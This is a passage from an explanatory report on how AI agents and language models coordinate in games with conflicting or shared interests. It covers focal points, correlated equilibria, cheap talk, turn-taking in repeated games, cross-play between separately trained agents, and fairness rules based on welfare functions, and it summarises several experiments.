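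In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. The team needs 8 steps if robot 1 takes G, because robot 2 then has to walk to H, but only 5 if robot 2 takes G. Both copies can work this out and choose robot 2 for G.

Across 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots, the robots agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time with five of the seven models. Agreement ranged from 60.6% with Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0% with Gemma 4 12B. With every model, the robots finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that gave the contested goal to the lowest-numbered robot.

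Gemma 4 E4B, which did badly in Bach or Stravinsky, agreed with its copies in 96.6% of conflicts. Changing the question probably helped, but so did the payoffs, because the robots shared the goal of finishing quickly as a team. If each robot had a different owner who wanted it to finish first, naming a winner would be another game of Bach or Stravinsky, in which each robot would prefer to name itself.

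### Options that stand out

Even agents with identical interests can fail to coordinate if several joint plans are equally good. Garrido-Merchán notes that a central planner can pick one, but separate agents may pick different ones. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often solve this problem by choosing a focal point, his term for an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. For example, many people say 1, 50 or 100 when asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger.

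Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 language models with people on two sets of such questions, originally used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often relied on shared cultural knowledge, while models favoured options that were central or came early in a list. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their results to human level or above.

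More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Two agents that do this will match only if their lists start with the same option.

Focal points are less reliable when the players disagree about which option is best. Schelling thought people would accept a focal point even if it put them at a disadvantage. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, he reasoned that once each side expects the other to settle on it, neither can do better by refusing.

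Experiments have given this idea limited support. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* reported that when payoffs were equal, people coordinated well on labels that stood out, but they often failed to coordinate when payoffs differed even slightly. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* notes that a payoff difference of as little as 2% could push coordination below the rate expected from random choice. It also cites later experiments with more mixed results, so focal points may still have some influence when interests conflict.

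One explanation is that people look at the payoffs first and use labels only to break ties. A player who has no idea what the other will do chooses their own favourite outcome. A player who thinks one step further expects this and chooses the other's favourite. They match only if one of them thinks one step further than the other. Two copies of a model would normally reason the same number of steps, so on this account they would match less often than two people.

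A focal point can still work if it gives something to each side. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss models play a game in which two players divide disks on a board. Each player separately assigns every disk to itself or the other player. If they agree on a disk, its owner gains its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of that value. Each disk creates the same kind of conflict as Bach or Stravinsky, but its position suggests an owner because one player is usually closer.

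The researchers paired the models' choices with choices people had made in an earlier study. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. It earned 28.5 on average, and the people earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also earned 28.5, but the people paired with it earned only 18.8. Instructing the larger model to be greedy slightly lowered its payoff, to 27.3.

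### A coin that everyone can see

A designer who cannot rely on a focal point can supply a signal, such as the shared coin toss in the earlier Bach or Stravinsky example. With a fair coin, the players always meet, and each averages 2.5 instead of 1.2. Neither gains by disobeying the coin. If it selects Stravinsky, the player who prefers Bach gets 2 by following it and nothing by going to Bach alone.

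The coin does not have to be fair. If it selects Bach with probability w, the player who prefers Bach averages 2 + w and the other averages 3 − w. Every value of w gives an equilibrium, so the players may still disagree about which coin to use. Agents that meet repeatedly can get the same averages without a coin by taking turns.

Copies of one model may need a rule that distinguishes them as well as a shared coin flip. If their only options are "insist" and "yield", both may insist when the coin lands heads. The rule could be that the agent with the lower identification number insists on heads and the other insists on tails. The number alone would be enough to coordinate them, but the coin makes the result fair.

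### Private recommendations

Following the coin is an example of a correlated equilibrium. In the general version, a coordinator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and tells each player only their own part. Let z(a, b) be the probability that the coordinator recommends a to one player and b to the other, and let u(a, b) be the first player's payoff. The first player has no reason to disobey if, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′:

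Σ z(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0, summed over all b.

The other player must meet the same kind of condition. In words, whatever the coordinator recommends to a player, following it must give that player at least as high an average payoff as any other action, given what the recommendation reveals about the other player.

Private recommendations can achieve more than a public coin. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) uses a game of chicken, a form of anti-coordination in which each player wants the bolder role but both lose badly if both take it. Two firms decide whether to expand in a market with room for only one expansion. Suppose the payoffs are:

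| | Stay small | Expand |
|---|---|---|
| Stay small | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Expand | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one firm expands and the other stays small, for a combined payoff of 9. In the third, each firm expands half the time, for a combined payoff of 7. If both stayed small they would get 10 between them, but then either firm would gain by expanding.

Now suppose an industry analyst chooses with equal probability among three recommendations: both stay small, only the first expands, or only the second expands. A firm that hears "expand" knows the other has heard "stay small", so it obeys and gets 7 instead of 5. A firm that hears "stay small" thinks the other is equally likely to expand or stay small. It expects 3.5 from staying small, the average of 5 and 2, and 3.5 from expanding, the average of 7 and 0, so it has no reason to disobey.

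Each firm averages 14/3, or about 4.67, compared with 4.5 from a fair public coin. Their combined payoff of 9.33 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium. The gain depends on the analyst advising each firm privately, because if both firms could see that the analyst had told both to stay small, each would expand.

A firm that hears "stay small" is indifferent here between obeying and expanding, so a small mistake about its payoffs could lead it to disobey. The analyst can make obeying clearly better by telling both firms to stay small only 20% of the time and telling each firm to expand alone 40% of the time. A firm that hears "stay small" then expects 3 from obeying and 2.33 from expanding, and the combined payoff falls only to 9.2.

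A coordinator can calculate the best distribution because the total payoff and the conditions for agents to follow its recommendations are both linear in the probabilities. The calculation becomes difficult with many agents because it needs a probability for every combination of actions, and ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations. Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu (2026), in *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure*, addressed this problem for simulated airlines whose planes were waiting to leave their gates. Every four minutes, a coordinator recommended which planes to release, and each airline could ignore the advice.

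In busy periods, the recommendations produced lower delay costs than a first-come, first-served system. The full calculation took longer than four minutes once nine planes were waiting, so the researchers also tried a shortcut limited to mixtures of equilibria in which no player randomises. It handled 14 planes in time, but delay costs were somewhat higher. In the game of the two firms, the same shortcut could match the public coin but could not produce the extra gain from private recommendations.

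Im and colleagues also simulated errors in the coordinator's estimates of the airlines' costs. When the shortcut ignored this uncertainty, at least one airline had reason to disobey in 10% to 20% of trials. Requiring a margin made disobedience less common. The simulated airlines simply minimised their costs, so the study does not test whether real companies or language models would follow such advice.

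Agents must also know how the coordinator chooses its recommendations. In *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, the analyst can get each firm a payoff of 5 by always telling both to stay small, as long as the firms wrongly believe that the three combinations of recommendations are equally likely. Agents with access to past records would soon notice that the recommendation never changes, and they would expand.

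Incomplete information can also do harm. In another example from the paper, two divisions of a company need to make the same choice, and each knows only how often consultants issue each recommendation. The divisions treat the two recommendations as independent and follow them, but the consultants always give them opposite advice, so the divisions never make the same choice.

### Talk without commitment

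Agents without a common signal may still be able to talk. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that do not directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages should sometimes be believed, but that they do not generally lead to efficient outcomes.

One message is enough for players to coordinate in a pure coordination game, and it can be enough in Bach or Stravinsky if only one player speaks. Charness points out that the speaker has no reason to lie, because a player who plans to go to Bach wants company there. The listener therefore believes the message and makes the same choice. The speaker gets 3 and the listener 2, so both would rather be the speaker. Choosing the speaker by a coin toss would give each an average of 2.5.

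A statement of intent is less convincing in the stag hunt. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes a disagreement about this between the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Aumann. Farrell argued that people should believe a statement if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Aumann argued that the speaker must also not want the listener to believe it when it is false. In the stag hunt where two hare hunters get 2 each, "I will hunt stag" passes Farrell's test but fails Aumann's. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare still wants the other to hunt stag, because the hare hunter then gets 3 instead of 2.

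If both players in Bach or Stravinsky speak at once, each may insist on their own favourite. Suppose each announces "insist" or "yield". If one insists and the other yields, they follow the announcements. Otherwise, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 1.2 to each. If the other player announces "insist" with probability m, announcing "insist" is worth 1.2m + 3(1 − m), and announcing "yield" is worth 2m + 1.2(1 − m). These are equal when m is 9/13, so each player announces "insist" about 69% of the time.

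One round of this talk raises the chance of meeting from 48% to 70% and each player's expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.75. If players can try again after incompatible announcements, the chance of meeting rises to 78% with two rounds and almost 80% with three, but it never exceeds 80%. Each player has less reason to give way now when more rounds remain. The expected payoff approaches 2, the payoff from yielding to a player who insists. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that such talk cannot produce complete coordination if players' interests conflict even slightly. He named the choice of compatibility standards as one application.

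Experiments with people fit this pattern. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, found that one-way messages worked best. Letting both players send messages led to more conflict, although one round of two-way messages was still better than silence, and three rounds were better than one. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) found that players reported their private information truthfully about 80% of the time and earned more when only one of them spoke.

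The best form of communication depends on the game. *Communication in Coordination Games*, by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, also tested games in which the safer choice leads to a worse outcome for everyone. Two-way messages always led to the better equilibrium in these games, but one-way messages did not always do so. When the obstacle is a lack of trust, both players need reassurance. In Bach or Stravinsky, one player has to give way, and letting both send messages can make that harder.

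Messages have not reliably helped language models in Bach or Stravinsky. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of GPT-4o and pairs of Llama 4 Maverick with payoffs of 10 and 7. The agents played one or ten rounds in English, Arabic or Vietnamese, and were told to be either cooperative or selfish. In half the experiments, each agent sent one message before every choice.

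Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. With messages, it improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. The effect of messages also varied by language. Llama earned as much or more with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly less in English and Arabic.

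The researchers ran each setting only ten times and the results varied widely, so the study does not establish that messages do harm. But the simple model of talk above predicts that one round would raise matching from 48% to 71% with these payoffs, and the agents showed no such consistent gain. Both AI models tested are now old. The study did not test one-way messages or several rounds of discussion before each choice, which worked better for people.

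## Repeated interaction and taking turns

Agents that interact repeatedly can settle a disagreement by taking turns getting the outcome each prefers. They don't need messages or a shared signal if they can work out from past rounds whose turn it is. But repetition also creates many new equilibria, which gives the agents more to disagree about.

### The folk theorem

In a repeated game, the same players play one game (the stage game) round after round and remember what happened. Payoffs usually count for less the later they come. With a discount factor of δ, a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. The factor can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. A player who receives u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on has an average payoff of:

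(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

A player's security level is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 3 and 2, this is 1.2, which a player guarantees by going to its favourite concert with probability 2/5.

A combination of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it. By the folk theorem, if a feasible combination gives every player i an average payoff vᵢ greater than its security level sᵢ, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs whenever δ is close enough to 1.

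*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the folk theorem for equilibria in which players would want to carry out their threats. With three or more players, the proof also requires that players' payoffs can vary separately, so that the others can punish one player without punishing themselves equally.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows how such threats work. Suppose both players cooperate, earning 6 each per round, until someone defects, and then both defect forever. A player who defects first gets 7 once and 1 in each later round, so cooperation holds if 6 ≥ 7(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/6. Cooperation fails if the players know which round is last. Both would defect in that round, so neither could threaten to punish a defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

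Rasmusen (1992) summarises the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. A single round of Bach or Stravinsky has three equilibria, which pay the two players 3 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1.2 each. Patient players who repeat the game can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than 1.2. They could average 2.5 each by alternating between the two concerts, or 2.9 and 2.1 by going to Bach nine times out of ten.

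They could also get stuck in a wasteful pattern where they meet at Bach, miss each other because both insist on their favorite, meet at Stravinsky, miss each other again, and then start over. Each player averages about 1.25. When δ is 0.98, neither gains by departing from this pattern if any departure would send them to the mixed equilibrium forever. Repetition makes a fair outcome possible but doesn't ensure that the players reach it.

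### Taking turns with one partner

Alternating gives each player an average of about 2.5 per round, instead of the 3 and 2 they would get by always going to Bach. Alternation is easier to sustain than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because each round is already an equilibrium of the stage game, so a player who goes to the wrong concert gets nothing that round. It therefore works without threats, even if the players are impatient or know which round is last.

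The players still have a small conflict over the order. The player whose preferred outcome comes first averages (3 + 2δ)/(1 + δ), and the other averages (2 + 3δ)/(1 + δ). With a discount factor δ of 0.9, these averages are 2.53 and 2.47. The gap grows to a third of a point when δ is 0.5. Reversing the order in every second pair of rounds (Bach, Stravinsky, Stravinsky, Bach) shrinks the gap to less than 0.01 when δ is 0.9.

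Settling who goes first is harder. If two agents both alternate, but both begin by insisting or both by yielding, they will make the same choice in every round and never take turns. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found this pattern in pairs of Qwen agents and pairs of Granite agents that played ten rounds without messages, in games that included Snowdrift, a form of anti-coordination. Both agents switched actions after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs, and in 88% of those pairs the two agents always made the same choice. Both agents switched after every round in 526 of 599 Granite pairs, and 80% of those pairs always made the same choice.

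In 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, both agents also switched actions every round in a game where one action was always best, so their switching was not a failed attempt to take turns. In the version of Snowdrift they played, perfect turn-taking would have given them no higher payoff than if both had always cooperated. Alternating behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence of turn-taking.

Players without an agreed order can randomise until they first coordinate. Suppose whoever gets its favourite in that round gives way in the next, and they alternate from then on. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each player insists on its favourite 53% of the time until they coordinate. This takes two rounds on average, and each player's expected average payoff is 2.27.

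If the first meeting instead decides the concert forever, each player insists on their preferred concert 84% of the time, they take nearly four rounds on average to meet, and the expected payoff is 1.96. Turn-taking therefore helps the players meet sooner and makes the result fairer, because less depends on which concert they attend first.

### Rotation among many agents

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied turn-taking in what they call the Honey-Jar Game. Several agents compete for one prize, and each repeatedly chooses whether to move towards it or stay put. An agent that reaches the prize alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed reward, such as 100 divided by the number of agents. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything. Agents that hold back also get nothing, so giving way is a greater sacrifice than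 in Bach or Stravinsky.

The best fair arrangement is a rotation in which each agent wins once per cycle. With ten agents and a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the first agent gets 2.6 times as much as the last, compared with 1.1 times for two agents. The ten agents must also all follow the same order, out of more than 3.6 million possible orders.

In larger groups, agents also have a reason to go out of turn. In a simpler version of the game, each agent chooses once per turn whether to go for the prize. With two agents, the one that should wait gains nothing by going, since both then get zero, but with three it gets 33 instead of nothing. Suppose that once any agent goes out of turn, the rotation ends and everyone rushes for the prize from then on. This threat deters the most tempted agent, which has just had its turn, only if δ is at least 0.53 with three agents and 0.77 with ten.

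Agents must also be able to detect breaches. If they see only a noisy public signal, they must be able to tell one agent's breach from another's, as *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) explains. A log that recorded a collision but not who caused it would not let them punish the right agent.

Communication can help when each agent sees only its neighbours' actions. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) cites a proof by Ben-Porath and Kahneman that covers this case but assumes players can make announcements to the whole group.

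In large groups, one agent's action may barely affect what the others observe. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) proved that under a precise version of this condition, every round of a repeated game must be close to an equilibrium of the stage game. Agents can still take turns in games like Bach or Stravinsky, where each round is an equilibrium, but they cannot sustain arrangements that depend on punishment, such as the rotation of three or more agents in the simpler game above.

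### Fairness scores that miss a lack of turn-taking

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 10 Q-learners to play the Honey-Jar Game and compared them with agents that moved at random. The learners often scored above 0.9 on ordinary fairness measures, where 1 is perfect. For example, five learners scored 0.96 on a comparison of total rewards, and three learners scored 0.99 on a comparison of wins. Yet the learners took turns less well than the random agents.

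The comparison of wins divides the lowest number of wins by the highest, counting only agents that won alone at least once. It ignores when the wins occurred. If it included agents that never won alone, one such agent would make the ratio zero, however evenly the others shared the wins.

The researchers' main alternation score instead looks at every run of n consecutive episodes, where n is the number of agents. Let f be the number of different agents that reached the prize in the run, t the total number of arrivals, and Yₖ the number of arrivals in episode k. The run scores:

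(f/t)² × Σ(n − Yₖ) / (n(n − 1))

The (f/t)² part falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the rest of the formula falls when agents collide. The overall score is the average across all runs. The difference between the two measures is easy to see with two agents, A and B, over 1,000 episodes:

| Who wins | Fewest wins ÷ most wins | Alternation score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in turn | 1 | 1 |
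| A twice, B twice, and so on | 1 | 0.62 |
| A for 500 episodes, then B for 500 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A always | 1 | 0.25 |

Comparing total rewards has a similar weakness, since agents earn equal amounts if they collide equally often. Counting arrivals instead of wins is worse. If all agents rush for the prize in every episode, they arrive equally often and get a perfect score, but earn nothing.

The next table shows the alternation scores for learners that could see who had won the previous episode. The last column converts each learner score into the number of agents that would produce it by rotating perfectly while the rest never reached the prize:

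| Agents | Learners | Random play | Learners' equivalent in perfectly rotating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.2 |

Random agents spread their wins around by chance. The learners' scores rose early in training, when the learners were still trying many actions, and then fell below the random agents' scores as the learners explored less. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that a learner could not connect giving way now with winning several episodes later, especially while the other agents were also changing their behavior.

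The reward described above gave some learners little reason to rotate, because an agent that always arrived with some of the others earned as much as it would have averaged in a perfect rotation. However, cutting the reward for shared arrivals to 100/n² hardly changed the scores.

Some of the learners saw only the agents' positions in the current episode. According to the paper, they too could have represented a rotation, but this seems wrong for a fixed rule without randomness. Every episode starts from the same position, so such a rule would produce the same result every time. Learners that knew the last winner could have rotated, with each agent moving only after the one before it in the order had won.

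The study used one set of learning settings and mostly very simple learners, so its results don't show that more capable agents would fail. A neural-network version did about as badly with three agents, but it had no memory of past winners. People can do better in a related two-player game. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which players took turns much more often when they could watch each other approach the rewards.

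### Reputation when partners change

An agent that gives way to a partner it never meets again can get its turn only from another agent. Its later partners therefore need information about its past encounters. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) describes research, including work by Kandori and Ellison, on players who meet at random. Depending on what these players can observe, either a folk theorem holds or every equilibrium leaves them with only their security level, the payoff each can guarantee itself.

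In Bach or Stravinsky, even a simple record would help. Suppose each agent carries a public mark showing whether it got its favourite or gave way the last time it coordinated. When two agents with different marks meet, the one that gave way last time gets its favourite. Half of the agents have each mark, so this rule settles half of all encounters. If the remaining pairs do no better than in the one-shot mixed equilibrium, agents match 74% of the time instead of 48%, and their average payoff is 1.85 instead of 1.2. A running balance of turns given and taken would leave fewer pairs tied.

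A record of past actions would also need to show whose turn it was. Otherwise, if an agent insisted on its preferred outcome last time, its next partner could not tell whether the agent was taking its turn or never gives way.

Such a record could even reward stubbornness. In a prisoner's dilemma, partners can protect themselves from a known defector by defecting. But in Bach or Stravinsky, an agent known for insisting on its preferred outcome would get 3 with each new partner, unless partners were willing to give up 2 to refuse it. Agents must also be unable to shed their records easily. If newcomers started with a turn owed to them, an agent could take its turn, register under a new name and claim another.

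More information about a partner does not always help people either. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022) reports an experiment in which telling players about each other's intelligence disrupted coordination in repeated Bach or Stravinsky when the payoffs from the two options were fairly equal.

### Language models in repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and several other early models in ten-round games. In Bach or Stravinsky, when both agents chose the same option, the one that preferred it scored 10 points and the other scored 7. When GPT-4 played a scripted partner that alternated between the options, it chose its own favourite every time. It matched the partner in five rounds and scored 50 points, whereas matching in every round would have scored 85. It did the same when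 the researchers changed the payoffs, labels and cover story.

When asked to predict the partner's moves, GPT-4 did so correctly from the fifth round on. When told to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from the fifth round and matched the scripted partner 80% of the time. In a further experiment with 195 people, those who played with the prompted version coordinated more often and scored higher than those who played with the ordinary version.

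Better prediction did not always lead to turn-taking. Two prompted copies of GPT-4 chose the same option in all ten rounds, but it was always the first player's favourite. When a prompted copy played an ordinary one, they matched in nine or ten rounds, nearly always on the ordinary copy's favourite.

These results come from models that developers have long since replaced. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested somewhat newer models in repeated Bach or Stravinsky, and all of them coordinated better in later rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. Agents can also match by always choosing the same option, so a high match rate does not show that they took turns.

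Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85. Each rate combines two versions of Bach or Stravinsky with two stag hunts, a focal-point game and matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Affonso gives no separate result for Bach or Stravinsky, so the study does not show whether newer models share GPT-4's stubbornness.

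Even perfect coordinators would not score 1 on this combined measure, because good players of matching pennies match only half the time. If all six games counted equally, the highest rate to expect would be about 0.92. The nine larger models played only scripted opponents, which in Bach or Stravinsky either always chose the same option or alternated between the two. The tests therefore did not show how two of these models would settle a disagreement.

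Cooperation rates varied much more. In ten games that included prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games, they ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models faced different opponents, which could explain part of the gap. But most of it probably comes from the models themselves, because Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, compared with 2% for GPT-5 Nano.

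Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations, and not always in the same direction:

| Model line | Cooperation rates, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6% |
| OpenAI's larger models | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 8%, Gemini 2.5 28%, Gemini 3 57% |
| Google's Pro models | Gemini 3 56%, Gemini 3.1 36% |

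The figures for the larger models are less certain, because Affonso ran only one trial of each against each opponent in each game.

Some models responded strongly to a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. As noted above, a known ending gives agents no reason to stop taking turns in Bach or Stravinsky, but it does give them a reason to stop when giving way depends on the threat of later punishment.

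Changes between model versions matter most for arrangements that rely on reciprocity. An agent may give way today because it expects its partner to do the same tomorrow. If the partner's developer replaces the underlying model in between, the partner's past behaviour may be a poor guide to whether it will reciprocate.

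## Agents trained separately with different ideas of fairness

Developers usually train an agent through self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself or with partners that learn at the same time. High self-play scores can overstate how well the agent will coordinate with separately trained agents, because each training run may settle on a different equilibrium.

Suppose a company trains ten pairs of agents on Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 3 and 2. Five pairs learn to meet at the Bach concert and five at the Stravinsky concert. Every pair meets in every round, so training looks completely successful. But if the company pairs agents from two different runs, they have only a 44% chance of having learned the same concert, and otherwise they never meet. The company would discover this only by testing separately trained agents together, which researchers call cross-play.

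Torges expects the problem to be worse when different developers train the agents, because an agent does best with partners like those it trained with. He compares this to people from different cultures playing the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% of the money among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

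### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

In zero-shot coordination, agents from different developers must work together the first time they meet, without talking beforehand or training further. The developers may agree on a general training method, but not on a strategy for a particular game.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both get 10 if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing anything, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

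"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well if both players follow the same convention, but Bob is wrong every time if they follow opposite ones. Two agents that each picked a convention at random would average 0, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

Other-play is a training method that leads agents to the safe choice. During training, it randomly swaps interchangeable labels in one partner's version of the game. If it swaps "cat" and "dog" half the time, any convention about the light earns 10 and −10 equally often, for an average of 0, but removing the wall still earns 5. Agents trained separately with this method therefore all learn to remove the wall.

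Language models often fail to make this choice. Hayler and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so its copies could coordinate, but GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean a dog. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal.

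Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always removed it.

The researchers then instructed all the agents to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention, and the agents consistently removed the wall. When the models chose their moves directly, the instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped less when the models wrote programs to play for them. It also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played.

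Researchers are also looking for better signals and harder tests. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) presents a method that lets agents coordinate on what they are both attending to. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes tests that pair agents trained with different algorithms, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well coordination methods work when implementations differ.

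None of this settles a real conflict of interest. In Cat & Dog, Alice and Bob get the same payoff, so neither minds which convention they use. Other-play also helps only where a game has interchangeable labels. In Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 3 and 2, swapping both the concerts and the players leaves the game unchanged, but there is no move like removing the wall in Cat & Dog. Agents that respected this symmetry would insist on their preferred concert with the same probability in either role, so each could expect at most 1.25, the same as identical copies.

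If the payoffs are asymmetric, no swap of players or concerts leaves the game unchanged, so other-play doesn't rule out either concert. Someone then has to decide which outcome is better.

### Three rules that give three answers

The lopsided version of the game mentioned earlier has these payoffs:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A welfare function is a rule that scores outcomes for the whole group. If the players can toss a shared coin that selects Bach with probability w, the row player averages 2 + 2w and the column player 2 − w. Three common welfare functions then give three different answers:

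| Rule | Score | Best choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 4 + w | Always Bach | 4, 1 |
| Payoff of the worst-off player | 2 − w | Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Product of payoffs (Nash) | (2 + 2w)(2 − w) | Fair coin | 3, 1.5 |

The Nash rule multiplies the players' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree, which is zero for both here. The product is 4.5 if a fair coin decides between the concerts and 4 if they settle on either concert alone.

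Part of the disagreement is about whether the two players' payoffs are comparable. Doubling the column player's payoffs makes the game symmetric, with payoffs of (4, 2) and (2, 4), and a fair coin flip becomes the obvious compromise. If the numbers express only each player's own preferences, this doubling doesn't change the game in substance. The Nash rule's choice also stays the same. The other two rules assume that a point is worth the same to both players, which may be reasonable if the payoffs are in money but is harder to defend if they measure satisfaction.

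Welfare functions can still exclude some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function must rank (15, 10) as highly as (10, 15), which both players would prefer to (1, 11). It therefore cannot choose (1, 11) if it always ranks an outcome higher when both players prefer it. The same test can't decide between (4, 1) and (2, 2), because neither is better for both players, even after swapping their payoffs.

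An agent trained to maximise the players' total payoff goes to Bach, and one trained to help the worst-off player goes to Stravinsky. If they play each other, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, in which independently trained agents follow rules that are each reasonable but inconsistent with each other.

### Testing agents with different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested how much damage such disagreement does, using small neural networks and simpler learners. They compared two games that have one obvious form of cooperation with two that do not:

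| Game | How it works | Room for dispute over fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Players cooperate or defect | No |
| Coin Game | Any coin is worth 1, but taking the other player's coin costs that player 2 | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | The game above, with payoffs of 4, 1 and 2, 2 | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Players must take "cooperation" coins together, which benefits one of them more, but can take "disagreement" coins of their own colour alone | Yes |

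In the last game, taking only cooperation coins maximises the total. A more equal arrangement sometimes lets the less favoured player take a disagreement coin.

The researchers used two kinds of learning algorithm. The first, LOLA, accounts for how changing the agent's strategy will affect the other agent's next learning step. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but different runs on the asymmetric game still settled on different concerts. Agents can therefore end up with incompatible standards even if nobody gave them a rule about fairness.

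The second algorithm, a form of tit-for-tat called amTFT(w), needs a welfare function w from its designer. It learns a cooperative policy that maximises w and a punishment policy that minimises its partner's reward. During play, the agent compares what its partner gained from each move with what the partner would have gained under the cooperative policy, and punishes the partner if it gains too much.

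Some of these agents maximised the sum of payoffs, V₁ + V₂. Others also subtracted a penalty for inequality:

V₁ + V₂ − β × E|e₁ − e₂|

Here e₁ and e₂ are running totals of each player's rewards that give more weight to recent ones, E is the average over possible courses of play, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The researchers scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result under at least one of the welfare functions. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two games where agents could disagree about which outcome was best, pairing separately trained agents lowered scores slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

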